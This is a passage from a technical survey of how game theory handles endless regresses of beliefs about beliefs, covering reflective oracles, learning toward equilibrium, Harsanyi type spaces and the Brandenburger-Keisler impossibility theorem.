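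3. For each action a, it takes every strategy π in the class and multiplies π's weight by the probability that π gives to the past moves followed by a. It adds up the results, divides the total by ζ(past), and plays a with the resulting probability.
4. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, in which case Q sometimes runs forever. The oracle completes Q, and the completed strategy is ζ.

Q queries the oracle about Q instead of running Q, so it doesn't start an endless loop. The probability that ζ gives to the past moves followed by a is ζ(past) times the probability of playing a. This multiplication cancels the division in step 3, leaving at least the weighted total over all strategies. None of the terms in that total is negative, so the total is at least as large as π's term. ζ therefore gives every sequence of moves at least π's weight times the probability that π gives it, so c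 is the weight of π.

The best response to ζ is in the class, by the same tie-breaking argument as before, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that play in any repeated game with computable payoffs almost surely comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, though it doesn't bound how long this takes. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up close to tossing fair coins. They randomise because their forecasts make them exactly indifferent and the oracle breaks the tie at random, not because Bayesian reasoning requires it.

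Players who already know each other's programs don't have to learn. For any computable game, each player's program can reconstruct the code of all the players and use the oracle to work out a best response to the others. Together these programs form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one that holds even after unexpected moves. Learning players can't be expected to reach such an equilibrium, since they may never find out what an opponent would do in a situation that doesn't arise.

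### Players who don't know the rules

In the more general setting, the players don't know the rules, the payoffs, or even that they have opponents. Their priors over the reflective class still contain a grain of truth, but Bayesian players can now fail badly.

Leike and colleagues show this in matching pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. Even repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Odd always plays heads, so Even wins two thirds of the rounds and Odd wins one third. This is far from an equilibrium, because Even could win every round by always playing heads, and Odd could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Yet both players can be Bayesian if each has a *dogmatic* prior, which gives very high probability to worlds where any departure from its present routine brings a reward of 0 forever. Odd earns an average of a third of a point per round and expects almost nothing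 from playing tails. It therefore never plays tails, and so never sees evidence against its belief.

A player who knows the rules can't be frightened in this way. Odd would know that flipping a fair coin would win it half the rounds on average against any opponent, so it wouldn't settle for winning a third.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, adds the missing exploration. The player draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Each stretch lasts until the rewards still to come are only a small fraction of the total that remained when the stretch began. If every round counts for 90% as much as the one before, this fraction falls below half after 7 rounds and below 1% after 44. The player lowers the cutoff over time, so the stretches get longer. In the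 example, Odd sooner or later draws a hypothesis on which tails is harmless, plays tails and finds that nothing terrible happens.

If every player uses Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then in any computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that each player is playing an ε-best response converges to 1. This is the main convergence result of the 2016 paper, and Wyeth and colleagues give cleaner proofs of it.

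The drawback is that these players aren't rational in Kalai and Lehrer's sense, since they act on a hypothesis drawn at random even when a different action would be best given their beliefs as a whole. The measure of success is also lenient, since it compares a player's prospects only with the best it could still achieve from its present position. If the threat of permanent zero reward had been real, Odd would have lost all future reward by testing it, but would have counted as optimal from then on because it could no longer do better. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves a stronger guarantee for Thompson sampling, that its total losses grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but the proof assumes an environment in which the player can recover from its mistakes.

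### Limit-computable strategies

The existence proof of Fallenstein and colleagues gives no way to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable. The program whose guesses converge to its answers works by trial and error:

1. It numbers all the questions. At stage k it has a table of answers to the first k questions, each of them a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
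2. It runs the programs mentioned in those questions for k steps and checks that their outputs so far don't contradict the table.
3. If the table passes, it adds an answer to the next question, adjusting the old answers by no more than 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If every possible extension fails, it goes back and tries a different earlier table.

Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one series of tables never gets stuck. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program returns to each stage only finitely many times, and every answer converges.

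Nobody can tell when the program has gone back for the last time, because a contradiction may appear only after some program has run for a trillion steps. We can stop the search at any time and read off an answer, but we won't know how far it is from the right one. The search is also impractically large, with more than 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions alone, and even a player who had the oracle would still have to average over every program. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but suggest that practical methods could come from it. Limit-computability is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't guarantee anything about the answers we get by stopping the search.

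The existence of a limit-computable reflective oracle shows that reflective oracles can't generally serve as halting oracles, even though they answer questions about what programs output. If some program could decide halting with every reflective oracle, it could use the limit-computable one to work out that oracle's answer to any question without asking it that question. A version of the liar program could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite with certainty, and no reflective oracle can be right about such a program.

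### What becomes of the impossibility theorems?

The reflective class satisfies four of Nachbar's five conditions (learnability, caution, symmetry and consistency), so it must violate the fifth, purity. The class must therefore contain some random strategy for which it has no deterministic strategy that picks only actions the random one plays with at least some minimum probability.

Wyeth and colleagues give a contrary strategy for which the class contains no such partner. It uses a numbered list of all programs that may query the oracle. In round t, it queries the oracle on whether program t would play heads at this point with probability greater than one half, then plays the opposite of the answer. If a deterministic strategy in the class is program n, the contrary strategy is certain to play the other side in round n, so the deterministic strategy picks an action to which the contrary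 strategy gives zero probability. The contrary strategy is also on the list, and in the round with its own number it is in the same position as the liar program and plays each side with probability one half.

This blocks Nachbar's proof at the step where he replaces a random best response with a deterministic one, which an evil twin then defeats. The obvious replacement is to play heads whenever heads and tails are equally good. But a program can't in general recognise an exact tie, so this strategy may not be in the class, and if it isn't, neither is its evil twin.

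The construction is consistent with Nachbar's theorem because the reflective class violates the theorem's purity condition. A class containing only fair coins also violates purity, but the reflective class contains every computable strategy, so it is rich enough to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

The reflective oracle does less to address Nachbar's broader point, that players can predict and optimise together only if their beliefs are in equilibrium before the first round. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. When Odd is indifferent, the oracle sets Odd's probabilities, and the same oracle helps determine Even's forecasts. The players do learn which program they are facing, but only because the oracle makes their beliefs agree before play starts.

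Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range. A payoff drawn this way is almost certain to be a number that no program can compute, which puts the player outside the reflective class. Wyeth and colleagues add that Foster and Young's argument couldn't work inside the class, because forecasts there depend partly on how the oracle completes programs that never halt, so the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

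This avoids the theorem by excluding the payoffs the theorem covers. Foster and Young had argued that exact indifference would be a coincidence, but the oracle is designed to produce such coincidences. The exclusion is defensible, since nobody can calculate with an uncomputable payoff. A player could round her payoffs to the nearest billionth of a dollar, which would make them computable and cost her almost nothing. But she would then be optimising only approximately, and Foster and Young had already found that approximate optimisers can learn to play near equilibrium without an oracle.

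### One oracle for everybody

Each reflective oracle defines a class of strategies, and every such class contains all the ordinary computable strategies. A player with any reflective oracle can therefore learn to predict an ordinary program. But an opponent's best response may consult the opponent's oracle to break ties. If that oracle differs from the player's, the best response may lie outside the player's class, and the player's beliefs could then lack a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether all the classes have any other strategies in common.

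Wyeth and colleagues consider whether the shared oracle could describe people. People have limited computing power, so any chain of guesses about each other's guesses has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. That seems fair, but two people who stop at different points would not predict each other correctly, and the model assumes that they stop at matching ones. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption more sensible for a single agent that predicts its own behaviour, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world.

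Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an agent of this kind. AIXI plans by considering what it could do at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones from its past behaviour, as it might predict another agent's. Some reinforcement-learning systems similarly train a model on the results of computationally intensive searches, then use the model to guide their choices. The argument that Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI assumed that the class it uses to predict itself contains its own strategy. Catt and colleagues had not constructed such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class satisfies this assumption.

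The argument also requires, roughly, that an unusual action not leave the agent's predicted later behaviour much further from optimal than a typical action would. Wyeth and colleagues did not establish this condition, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that it fails for mixtures with Solomonoff's weighting.

### Agents inside their own hypotheses

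Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, a mostly Google group that includes Hutter, extend the reflective class from environments to whole universes, where a universe is a single program that outputs both the agent's actions and everything it observes. If an agent that models universes thinks another agent runs a similar program, it can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect. The difference comes from the rule for choosing actions, and a reflective oracle can support either rule.

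The mixture over these universes again belongs to its own class, so the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. But agents who reason like this don't generally settle into a Nash equilibrium, because the definition of Nash equilibrium leaves out what one player's choice reveals about another's. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. They prove that such agents converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind if their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

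They also object that a reflective oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt, which then influence the average forecast, though such programs should arguably contribute nothing. They concede that this does little harm to prediction, because forecasts still converge in any computable universe. Their alternative is an oracle that answers questions about one particular predictor, such as whether it assigns a probability greater than p to the next bit being 1. The predictor is a weighted average over programs that may query this same oracle, and programs that never halt add nothing to it.

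Programs may ask this oracle only a limited number of questions for each bit they output, so the agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. All the agents must also have the same prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Assuming that strangers share their initial beliefs as well as an oracle is even less realistic than assuming they share an oracle alone. The assumption may be more realistic for copies of one AI model, which Meulemans and colleagues give as an example of agents that are similar because they have a common origin.

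## How does game theory close the regress of beliefs about beliefs?

Reflective oracles are meant for players who are programs, but the regress also arises when nobody has specified how the players reason. Suppose Ann and Bob are bidding against each other for a house whose foundations may be sound or cracked. Ann's best bid depends on how likely she thinks the foundations are to be sound and on how much Bob will bid. To predict his bid, she needs beliefs about his beliefs, including his beliefs about hers. The resulting endless series of beliefs is Ann's belief hierarchy.

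### Harsanyi's types

In a three-part paper published in 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to avoid writing the series out. He gave each player a set of possible *types*. A type summarises a player's payoffs and beliefs, which Harsanyi described as "certain physical, social, and psychological attributes" of the player. Each player knows their own type but generally not the others'. A player's belief is then a single probability distribution over the facts and the other players' types.

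In this invented example, Ann and Bob can each be optimistic or pessimistic about the house. Each row gives the beliefs of one type.

| | Sound, other optimistic | Sound, other pessimistic | Cracked, other optimistic | Cracked, other pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic Ann** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Pessimistic Ann** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Optimistic Bob** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
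| **Pessimistic Bob** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If Ann is optimistic, she thinks the foundations are sound with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. She also thinks Bob is optimistic with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. An optimistic Bob thinks the foundations are sound with probability 0.8, and he is 90% sure that Ann is optimistic. So Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob is 90% sure she puts the probability of sound foundations at 0.7. We can work out further levels in the same way, so these four rows determine every level of the players' beliefs. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, says the strength of Harsanyi's approach is that it makes such beliefs easy to represent.

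Some situations need infinitely many types, but a short rule can still describe all the types. One example is the email game, which Oyama's lecture slides *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (2015) present as a type space. The world is in one of two states, and only Ann learns which. In one of the states, her computer sends Bob's computer a message. Each computer automatically replies to every message it receives, but any message may get lost, and then the exchange stops. A player's type is the number of messages that player's computer has sent.

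Suppose each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. If Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply, she knows the state, but she thinks there is a 1/1.9, or 53%, chance that her message never arrived and Bob doesn't know it. If her computer has sent two messages and received no reply to the second, she knows that Bob knows the state. But there is a 53% chance that her second message got lost, in which case Bob doesn't know that she knows this. Each further message settles one more level of the hierarchy, but no number of them settles every level.

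Whoever chooses a type space may leave out types that matter, as Heifetz and Samet (1998) describe in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*. In the table above, for example, nobody thinks the foundations are 55% likely to be sound. We could add such a type, but other beliefs would still be missing. A modeller can be sure of leaving nothing out only if there is a *universal* type space, which contains all the others.

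### From a hierarchy to a single belief

To find a universal space, Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, returned to the full hierarchies that Harsanyi had avoided. The first level of optimistic Ann's hierarchy is just the number 0.7, her probability that the foundations are sound. The second level is a probability distribution over the foundations and Bob's first-level belief together:

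- sound, and Bob's probability is 0.8: 0.5
- sound, and Bob's probability is 0.2: 0.2
- cracked, and Bob's probability is 0.8: 0.1
- cracked, and Bob's probability is 0.2: 0.2

The second level has to cover the foundations and Bob's opinion jointly because Ann may treat his opinion as evidence about the foundations. Learning that he was optimistic would raise her probability that they are sound to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, while learning that he was pessimistic would lower it to 50%.

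The third level is a distribution over the foundations and the first two levels of Bob's beliefs, and so on. A hierarchy is *coherent* if each level agrees with the one below it on everything they both cover. The first two lines of Ann's second level add up to 0.7, the probability her first level gives to sound foundations. If they had been 0.4 and 0.2, they would have added up to 0.6, and her hierarchy would have been incoherent.

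A coherent hierarchy fixes what Ann believes about the whole of Bob's hierarchy, even though no single level of hers covers all of it. Take the claim that Bob thinks the foundations are probably sound, thinks that Ann probably thinks so, thinks that she probably thinks that he thinks so, and so on forever. Some level of Ann's hierarchy gives a probability to the first clause, a higher level gives one to the first two clauses together, and so on. Adding a clause cannot raise the probability, so these probabilities approach a limit, which the ordinary rules of probability require to be the probability of the whole claim. A theorem of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov guarantees that, in well-behaved spaces, exactly one probability measure over all the levels agrees with every one of them.

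Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel used this theorem in their more elementary construction of 1993, *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (reprinted in 2023). For two players, it works as follows:

1. Start with every possible hierarchy and keep only the coherent ones. By Kolmogorov's theorem, each one amounts to a belief about the facts and the other player's hierarchy. Every such belief also comes from exactly one coherent hierarchy.
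2. Some of these beliefs give positive probability to the other player being incoherent. Discard the hierarchies that hold them.
3. Then discard any hierarchy that gives positive probability to the ones just discarded, and repeat this step forever.
4. The players whose hierarchies survive are coherent, certain that the other player is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. These hierarchies are the types.

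If S is the set of possible facts, T the set of types and Δ(X) the set of probability measures on X, the result is

T = Δ(S × T).

The equals sign means that each type corresponds to exactly one belief about the facts and the other player's type, and every such belief to exactly one type, with nearby types matching nearby beliefs. Mertens and Zamir had already proved this for any finite number of players when the set of facts is compact. They also showed that the universal type space contains every type space without redundant types. The universal space is very large even with two possible facts, but they proved that a finite type space can approximate any part of it that is itself a type space as closely as we like. This gives some support to economists who use a few types, as in the house example.

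### Why there is no contradiction

The equation would have no solution if a belief were the set of possibilities that the player hasn't ruled out, and any set were allowed. By Cantor's argument, a set always has more subsets than members, so there would be more beliefs than types, and some beliefs would have no corresponding type.

But a belief in this construction is a probability measure, which gives probabilities only to certain sets. We build these sets from simple events, such as Bob giving sound foundations a probability of at least 0.6, by negating events and combining sequences of them. In the house example, the probabilities of a numbered list of simple events determine the whole measure. Each belief can therefore be represented by a sequence of real numbers, and there are no more such sequences than there are real numbers. A finite set of types would still be too small, because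 even two types allow infinitely many probability distributions over them. But if there are as many types as real numbers, there are enough to match every belief about them with a different type. The problem returns for some other notions of belief, and *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) likens the resulting impossibility theorem to Russell's paradox.

Players in a type space can also be wrong about each other. The two programs that played matching pennies led to a contradiction because both had to predict correctly. In an example from Brandenburger, one player is badly mistaken. Ann can take $2 and leave Bob $1, or pass. If she passes, Bob can take $4 and leave her $1, or pass. If he passes, Ann can take $4 and leave him $3, or pass again, which gives Bob $6 and her $3.

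Ann is certain that Bob will pass, so she plans to pass once and then take $4 on her second turn. She expects him to pass because she wrongly believes that he sees a 50% chance of her passing twice, which would make passing worth $4.50 to him on average. In fact Bob is certain of her plan, so he takes $4 on his first turn and leaves her with $1. Both players choose optimally given their beliefs, and the model is consistent. As Brandenburger stresses, a model like this describes what the players happen to do and believe but doesn't predict it.

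### Beliefs about any facts, and knowledge

Kolmogorov's theorem needs topological assumptions about the space of facts, such as compactness. Heifetz and Samet asked whether a universal type space exists without such assumptions, when the set of facts has only the structure that probability theory requires. They had already found a coherent hierarchy for which no probability measure over all coherent hierarchies agrees with every level. So the coherent hierarchies don't always form a type space.

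A hierarchy of beliefs built level by level may have no probability measure that matches all its levels. "Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs" avoids this problem by collecting the hierarchies of every type in every possible type space. Each of these hierarchies already has such a measure, the one its type had in the original space. Together the hierarchies form a universal type space, which is unique apart from relabelling.

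In *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (1998), Heifetz and Samet proved that no universal space exists for knowledge if there are at least two players and two possible facts. Their result applies to the way economists usually model knowledge, which is to divide the possible states of the world into groups. A player can't tell the states in a group apart, and knows whatever is true in all of them.

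All the finite levels of a player's probabilistic beliefs together determine what lies beyond them, but the finite levels of a player's knowledge may not, because probability and knowledge behave differently at the limit of an endless sequence. Suppose someone has chosen a whole number. Ann can know that it is less than *some* whole number without knowing that it is less than a million or any other particular bound. But if she has a probability distribution over whole numbers, she must be at least 99% sure that the number is below some particular bound.

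Heifetz and Samet illustrated this with a coin toss and two players. At each level, each player is either sober or drunk. A player who is sober at level 0 knows how the coin fell, and a player who is sober at any later finite level knows whether the other was sober at the level before. From some finite level onwards, each player is drunk at every finite level.

The construction then adds a level after all the finite ones. A player who is sober there knows whether the other's last run of drunkenness began at an odd or an even level. He couldn't have learned this at any finite level, because once his own last run has begun, he can't rule out that the other's began a little later, at either an odd or an even level.

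More levels follow this one, and the same thing happens after every endless run of levels. Heifetz and Samet could therefore take any space of knowledge and build another that takes more levels to describe, and they proved that a space with fewer levels can't contain it. In *Hierarchies of knowledge* (1999), they built a standard space for each length of description, by analogy with the work of Mertens and Zamir.

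### Type spaces and reflective oracles

Type spaces and reflective oracles both contain the regress in a single self-referential object. Types are beliefs about types, and the oracle answers questions about programs that consult it. Their definitions otherwise have little in common.

| | Universal type space | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| **What it models** | Beliefs about facts and about beliefs | Programs that act |
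| **Source of actions** | A separate theory of equilibrium | The oracle's answers |
| **Size** | At least as many types as real numbers | As many programs as whole numbers |
| **Computability** | No program can compute most types | Some reflective oracles are limit-computable |
| **Choice among consistent solutions** | Left to the modeller | Made by the oracle |
| **What all players must share** | Certainty that everyone is coherent | The same oracle |

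The types in the house example don't determine any bids. Mertens and Zamir, following Harsanyi, get bids in a separate step that assigns an action to every type and requires each action to be a best response to the others. This is Nash equilibrium again, so types close the regress of beliefs about the house but not the regress of predictions about bids.

We can instead count actions among the facts, as Brandenburger does, so that types include beliefs about what the other player will do. For matching pennies, the universal space then includes a situation in which Even is certain that Odd will play heads, but Odd plays tails because he is certain that Even will play heads. Real bidders often misjudge each other, but a reflective oracle rules out such mistakes, so the players described by Fallenstein and colleagues need no separate equilibrium condition.

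The difference in size matters for learning. A Bayesian player can give every program a positive prior probability, but can't do the same for every type in the universal type space, because a prior can give positive probability to at most countably many types. The larger space is better for describing whatever people might believe, but a player could not learn by starting with a grain of truth for every type in it. Most types are also uncomputable. Even Ann's first-level belief can be any number from 0 to 1, and Wyeth and colleagues note that almost all real numbers are uncomputable.

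The universal type space is essentially unique because it includes every type. If both players win a dollar when their coins match, it includes types who expect heads, types who expect tails and types who are unsure, and the modeller has to specify which types the players are. If the players reason with a reflective oracle, the oracle determines which of these expectations they have.

The players in the universal type space need to share very little. They must be coherent, be certain that the others are coherent, and so on, which rules out only beliefs that contradict themselves or allow that someone else's might. Models of knowledge can require more. *How canonical is the canonical model*, by Heifetz, shows that many different ways of dividing up the states can fit the same statements about what the players know, so it is a substantive assumption that everyone knows which division is right.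 Sharing a reflective oracle is more demanding still, because two coherent players can consult oracles that break ties differently.

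## Can a model contain every belief the players can describe?

An economist who models what Ann and Bob believe about each other describes those beliefs in some language. Ann and Bob could presumably use the same language to think about each other, so a model that leaves nothing out should contain every belief they can describe in it. In 2006, Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, proved that no model can do this if a belief is a set of possibilities and the language includes ordinary logic. They start from a sentence that describes an impossible combination of beliefs:

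*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

"Assumes" has a technical meaning here. A player assumes only their strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Suppose Ann has ruled out every bid Bob could make for a house except $300,000 and $310,000. She believes that he will bid more than $250,000 and that he will bid less than $400,000, but she assumes that he will bid $300,000 or $310,000, which implies both of those beliefs.

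Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- Suppose she does. In her view, Bob's assumption is that she believes his assumption is wrong. She does believe this, so in her view his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose she doesn't. Then what Bob assumes about her is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong. She therefore does believe that it is wrong, which is again a contradiction.

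### From the sentence to a theorem

This argument relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof does not, because it uses only each player's beliefs about the other. In their models, each player has a set of possible states. In every state, a player considers at least one of the other player's states possible, and each player has at least one state in which they rule out some of the other's states. A state *sees* the states that the player in it considers possible. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that her state sees. She assumes the statement if her state also sees every state of his in which it is true.

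"Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" then becomes statement D, that Ann sees only states of Bob that do not see her actual state. Suppose that in some state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then every state of Bob that she sees must see exactly the states of Ann in which D is true.

1. If D is true in x, take any state of Bob that Ann sees. It sees every state in which D is true, so it sees x. But D says that no state she sees can see x.
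2. If D is false in x, Ann sees some state of Bob that sees x. That state sees only states in which D is true, so D is true in x after all.

A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction with the liar program by answering at random. Here a state is either possible or ruled out, so there is no intermediate answer.

So far, the argument shows only that Ann can't hold one particular belief. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model *complete* for a language if, whenever a statement about one player is true in at least one state, the other player has a state that assumes it. To prove that no model is complete, they need to show that "Bob assumes D" would be true in some state of any complete model. The language therefore has to contain a statement that is always true, along with these five:

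1. Bob rules out nothing.
2. Ann believes statement 1.
3. Bob believes statement 2.
4. D, that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong.
5. Bob assumes D.

In a complete model, Bob has a state in which he assumes the always-true statement, so statement 1 is true somewhere. Ann can then assume statement 1, so statement 2 is true somewhere. Bob can then assume statement 2, so statement 3 is true somewhere. Ann therefore has a state x in which she believes statement 3.

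D must be true in x. If it were false, Ann would see a state y of Bob that sees x. Statement 3 would be true in y, so statement 2 would be true in x, and statement 1 would be true in y. Since y rules out nothing and believes statement 2, statement 2 would be true in all of Ann's states. One of those states rules out nothing, so statement 1 would be true in all of Bob's states. This is a contradiction, because at least one of his states rules something out.

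Since D is true in x, Bob must have a state that assumes D, which makes statement 5 true somewhere. Ann must then have a state that assumes statement 5, but the proof has already shown that she can't even believe it. Every model therefore has a hole at one or more of the statements on this list. Ordinary logic with a symbol for "considers possible" can express all of them, so no model is complete for its own language of this kind.

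Brandenburger had earlier used Cantor's argument about subsets to prove a weaker result. But that proof requires a statement for every set of states, and a language with finitely many symbols has only as many statements as there are whole numbers. If the statements describe only facts such as bids, and each player has infinitely many states, we can give each player a state for every statement. The new theorem shows that we can't do this when the players can also describe each other's beliefs.

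The impossibility arises only when both players must be able to assume everything. It's easy to build a model in which only Ann can assume every non-empty set of Bob's states. The impossibility also depends on using assumption rather than belief. If the players only need to be able to *believe* every statement that is true in some state, Ann can believe any such statement by being certain of a single state in which it is true.

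### Why game theorists want complete models

Game theorists try to derive their predictions from what players believe about each other. In the game where Ann can take $2 or pass to Bob, backward induction predicts that she takes the $2 at once. Brandenburger observes that if beliefs are ordinary probabilities, this prediction doesn't follow even when both players are rational, both believe this, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will take the $2. He then expects never to move, so any plan for his move is optimal, including passing. Ann can therefore expect him to pass, and pass herself, without thinking him irrational.

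Ordinary probabilities don't restrict what a player plans to do after an event the player considered impossible. In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) study a requirement that players rule nothing out. A strategy is *admissible* if no alternative, including a mixture of strategies, does at least as well against everything the opponent might play and better against something. *Iterated admissibility* deletes all inadmissible strategies, then all those that are inadmissible in the smaller game, and so on. The game below has the same structure as one of their examples, but the payoffs are invented, with Ann's listed first.

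| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann plays middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays down** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up always earns Ann more than middle, so middle is eliminated first. Right is then never worse for Bob than left, and it is better against down, so left is eliminated next. Ann now earns 3 from down and 2 from up, so up is eliminated, leaving down and right.

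It isn't obvious what beliefs would lead the players there, because a player who rules nothing out can't also be certain that the opponent is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues resolve this conflict by giving each player a finite list of ranked hypotheses. Bob uses his second hypothesis only to choose between strategies that are equally good under his first, and so on down the list. Here, to "assume" an event means to treat it as infinitely more likely than its opposite, which is not what the word means in the paradox.

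Suppose Bob's first hypothesis is that Ann will play up. Left and right then both earn him 2, so he uses his second hypothesis to choose between them. If that hypothesis is that she will play middle, he plays left. If Ann expects him to play left, her best choice is up. Both players are rational, each assumes that the other is, and so on at every level, yet they don't play down and right.

This can happen if the model contains only one type of Ann, who expects left. Middle and down are both irrational for her, so Bob may rank them in either order. If we add a type of Ann who expects right, down becomes rational for that type, but middle is still irrational for every type. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must now rank down above middle, so he plays right. If Ann assumes that he reasons this way, she plays down.

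A complete model supplies such missing types for every game. A model is complete here if it has a type for every list of hypotheses that rules nothing out, and at least one type whose list does rule something out. *Admissibility in Games* proves that every finite game has a complete model, and that in such a model m levels of assuming rationality lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deletion. The example needs three rounds, so two levels are enough. Analyses of other deletion procedures also use a richness condition, and Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) explain why such a condition is crucial when the procedure deletes only strictly dominated strategies.

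Brandenburger and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. If a player's choice can affect that player's own payoff, and similar types hold similar beliefs, then no state of a complete model satisfies all the levels at once. Each further level requires Ann to treat a smaller set of Bob's states as infinitely more likely than the rest, and she needs another ranked hypothesis to do that. Her list of hypotheses is finite, so she eventually reaches the first one and can rank nothing above it.

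Unlike the 2006 theorem, this result allows complete models, but players in them can't carry their reasoning through every level. Any finite game needs only finitely many levels, so the theory still predicts down and right in the example. But it has no single condition on beliefs that gives the iteratively admissible strategies in every game. In 2008 Brandenburger and colleagues didn't know whether their result would still hold without the condition on similar types.

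### Restricting the language or the beliefs

Brandenburger and Keisler found that complete models exist if the players' language has no word for "not". Their *positive language* keeps "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". The players can still express many negative statements indirectly. For example, if Bob must play heads or tails, "Bob does not play heads" means "Bob plays tails", and "Ann does not believe that Bob will play heads" means that she thinks he might play tails.

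In these complete models, the players can't express D, but they can express its opposite, that Ann sees some state of Bob that sees her. The proof builds a model in which a player can assume any non-empty *compact* set of the other player's states, which here means a set that contains the limits of all sequences of its members. Each type is an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and there are enough such sequences for every compact set to have a type that assumes it. Every positive statement describes a compact set. If the players could also use "not", some statements would describe sets that aren't compact, because states outside a compact set may have a limit inside it.

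In *Hierarchies of Beliefs for Compact Possibility Models*, Mariotti, Meier and Piccione (2005) restrict the beliefs instead of the language. They build belief hierarchies as Mertens and Zamir do, but with compact sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. Their set of types T satisfies T = K(S × T), where S is the set of possible facts and K(X) is the collection of non-empty compact subsets of X. Every compact belief about the facts and the other player's type therefore belongs to some type.

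The restriction excludes some ordinary beliefs. If Bob can bid any amount up to a million dollars, Ann can assume that he will bid at most half a million. She can't assume that he will bid *less* than half a million, because bids below that amount can come as close to it as we like. This loss seems small for beliefs about prices but is harder to judge for beliefs about other beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether some language could express rationality and belief in rationality, have complete models for every game, and yield the standard predictions.

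### Why the universal type space survives

In the universal type space, every probability measure over the facts and the other player's types is the belief of some type. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a player with probabilistic beliefs may have no strongest belief. Suppose Ann thinks Bob's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a million dollars. Any exact amount then has probability zero, so she is certain that he won't bid exactly $500,000, and equally certain about every other exact amount. A belief that implied all these certainties would have to exclude every bid. Ann therefore has no assumption in Brandenburger and Keisler's sense, and the paradox doesn't arise.

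We could give her one by treating every state in the *support* of her probability measure as possible. The support is the smallest set that has probability one and contains all its limits. For Ann's belief about the bid, it is the whole range from zero to a million. If the universal space is compact, the theorem then applies to it, and we can use the list of statements to find the hole. For any state of Bob, some type of Ann is certain of exactly that state, so she can believe anything that is true in some state, and the same holds for Bob. Each player also has a type that rules out nothing. That leaves only D, so no type of Bob has a support that is exactly the set of states where D is true.

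The universal type space isn't guaranteed to contain such a type, because it has a type for every probability measure but not for every set. Bob can still be certain that D is true, for instance by being certain of one state in which it is. But he can't treat all the states in which D is true as possible and rule out all the others.

### Changing the logic

Other researchers have restated the paradox in different logics, partly to find out what it depends on. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (Karimi, 2018) summarises two of these attempts. In 2007 Eric Pacuit analysed the paradox in modal logic, which adds operators such as "Ann believes that" to ordinary logic. He showed that the impossibility is a theorem of a suitable hybrid logic, a kind of modal logic that can name individual states. In 2015 Can Başkent tried a set theory in which sets may contain themselves,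 and a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. The paradox persisted in both, though with different properties. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) recasts the paradox as a fixed-point theorem.

Karimi's own version tries to remove the self-reference. It follows a paradox that the philosopher Stephen Yablo published in 1993, an endless list of sentences, each saying that all the later ones are untrue. If the first sentence is true, the second is untrue, and so are all the sentences after it. But that is exactly what the second sentence says, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. If the first sentence is untrue, some later sentence is true, and the same argument applies to that one. No sentence refers to itself, although philosophers still dispute whether the list is free of circularity.

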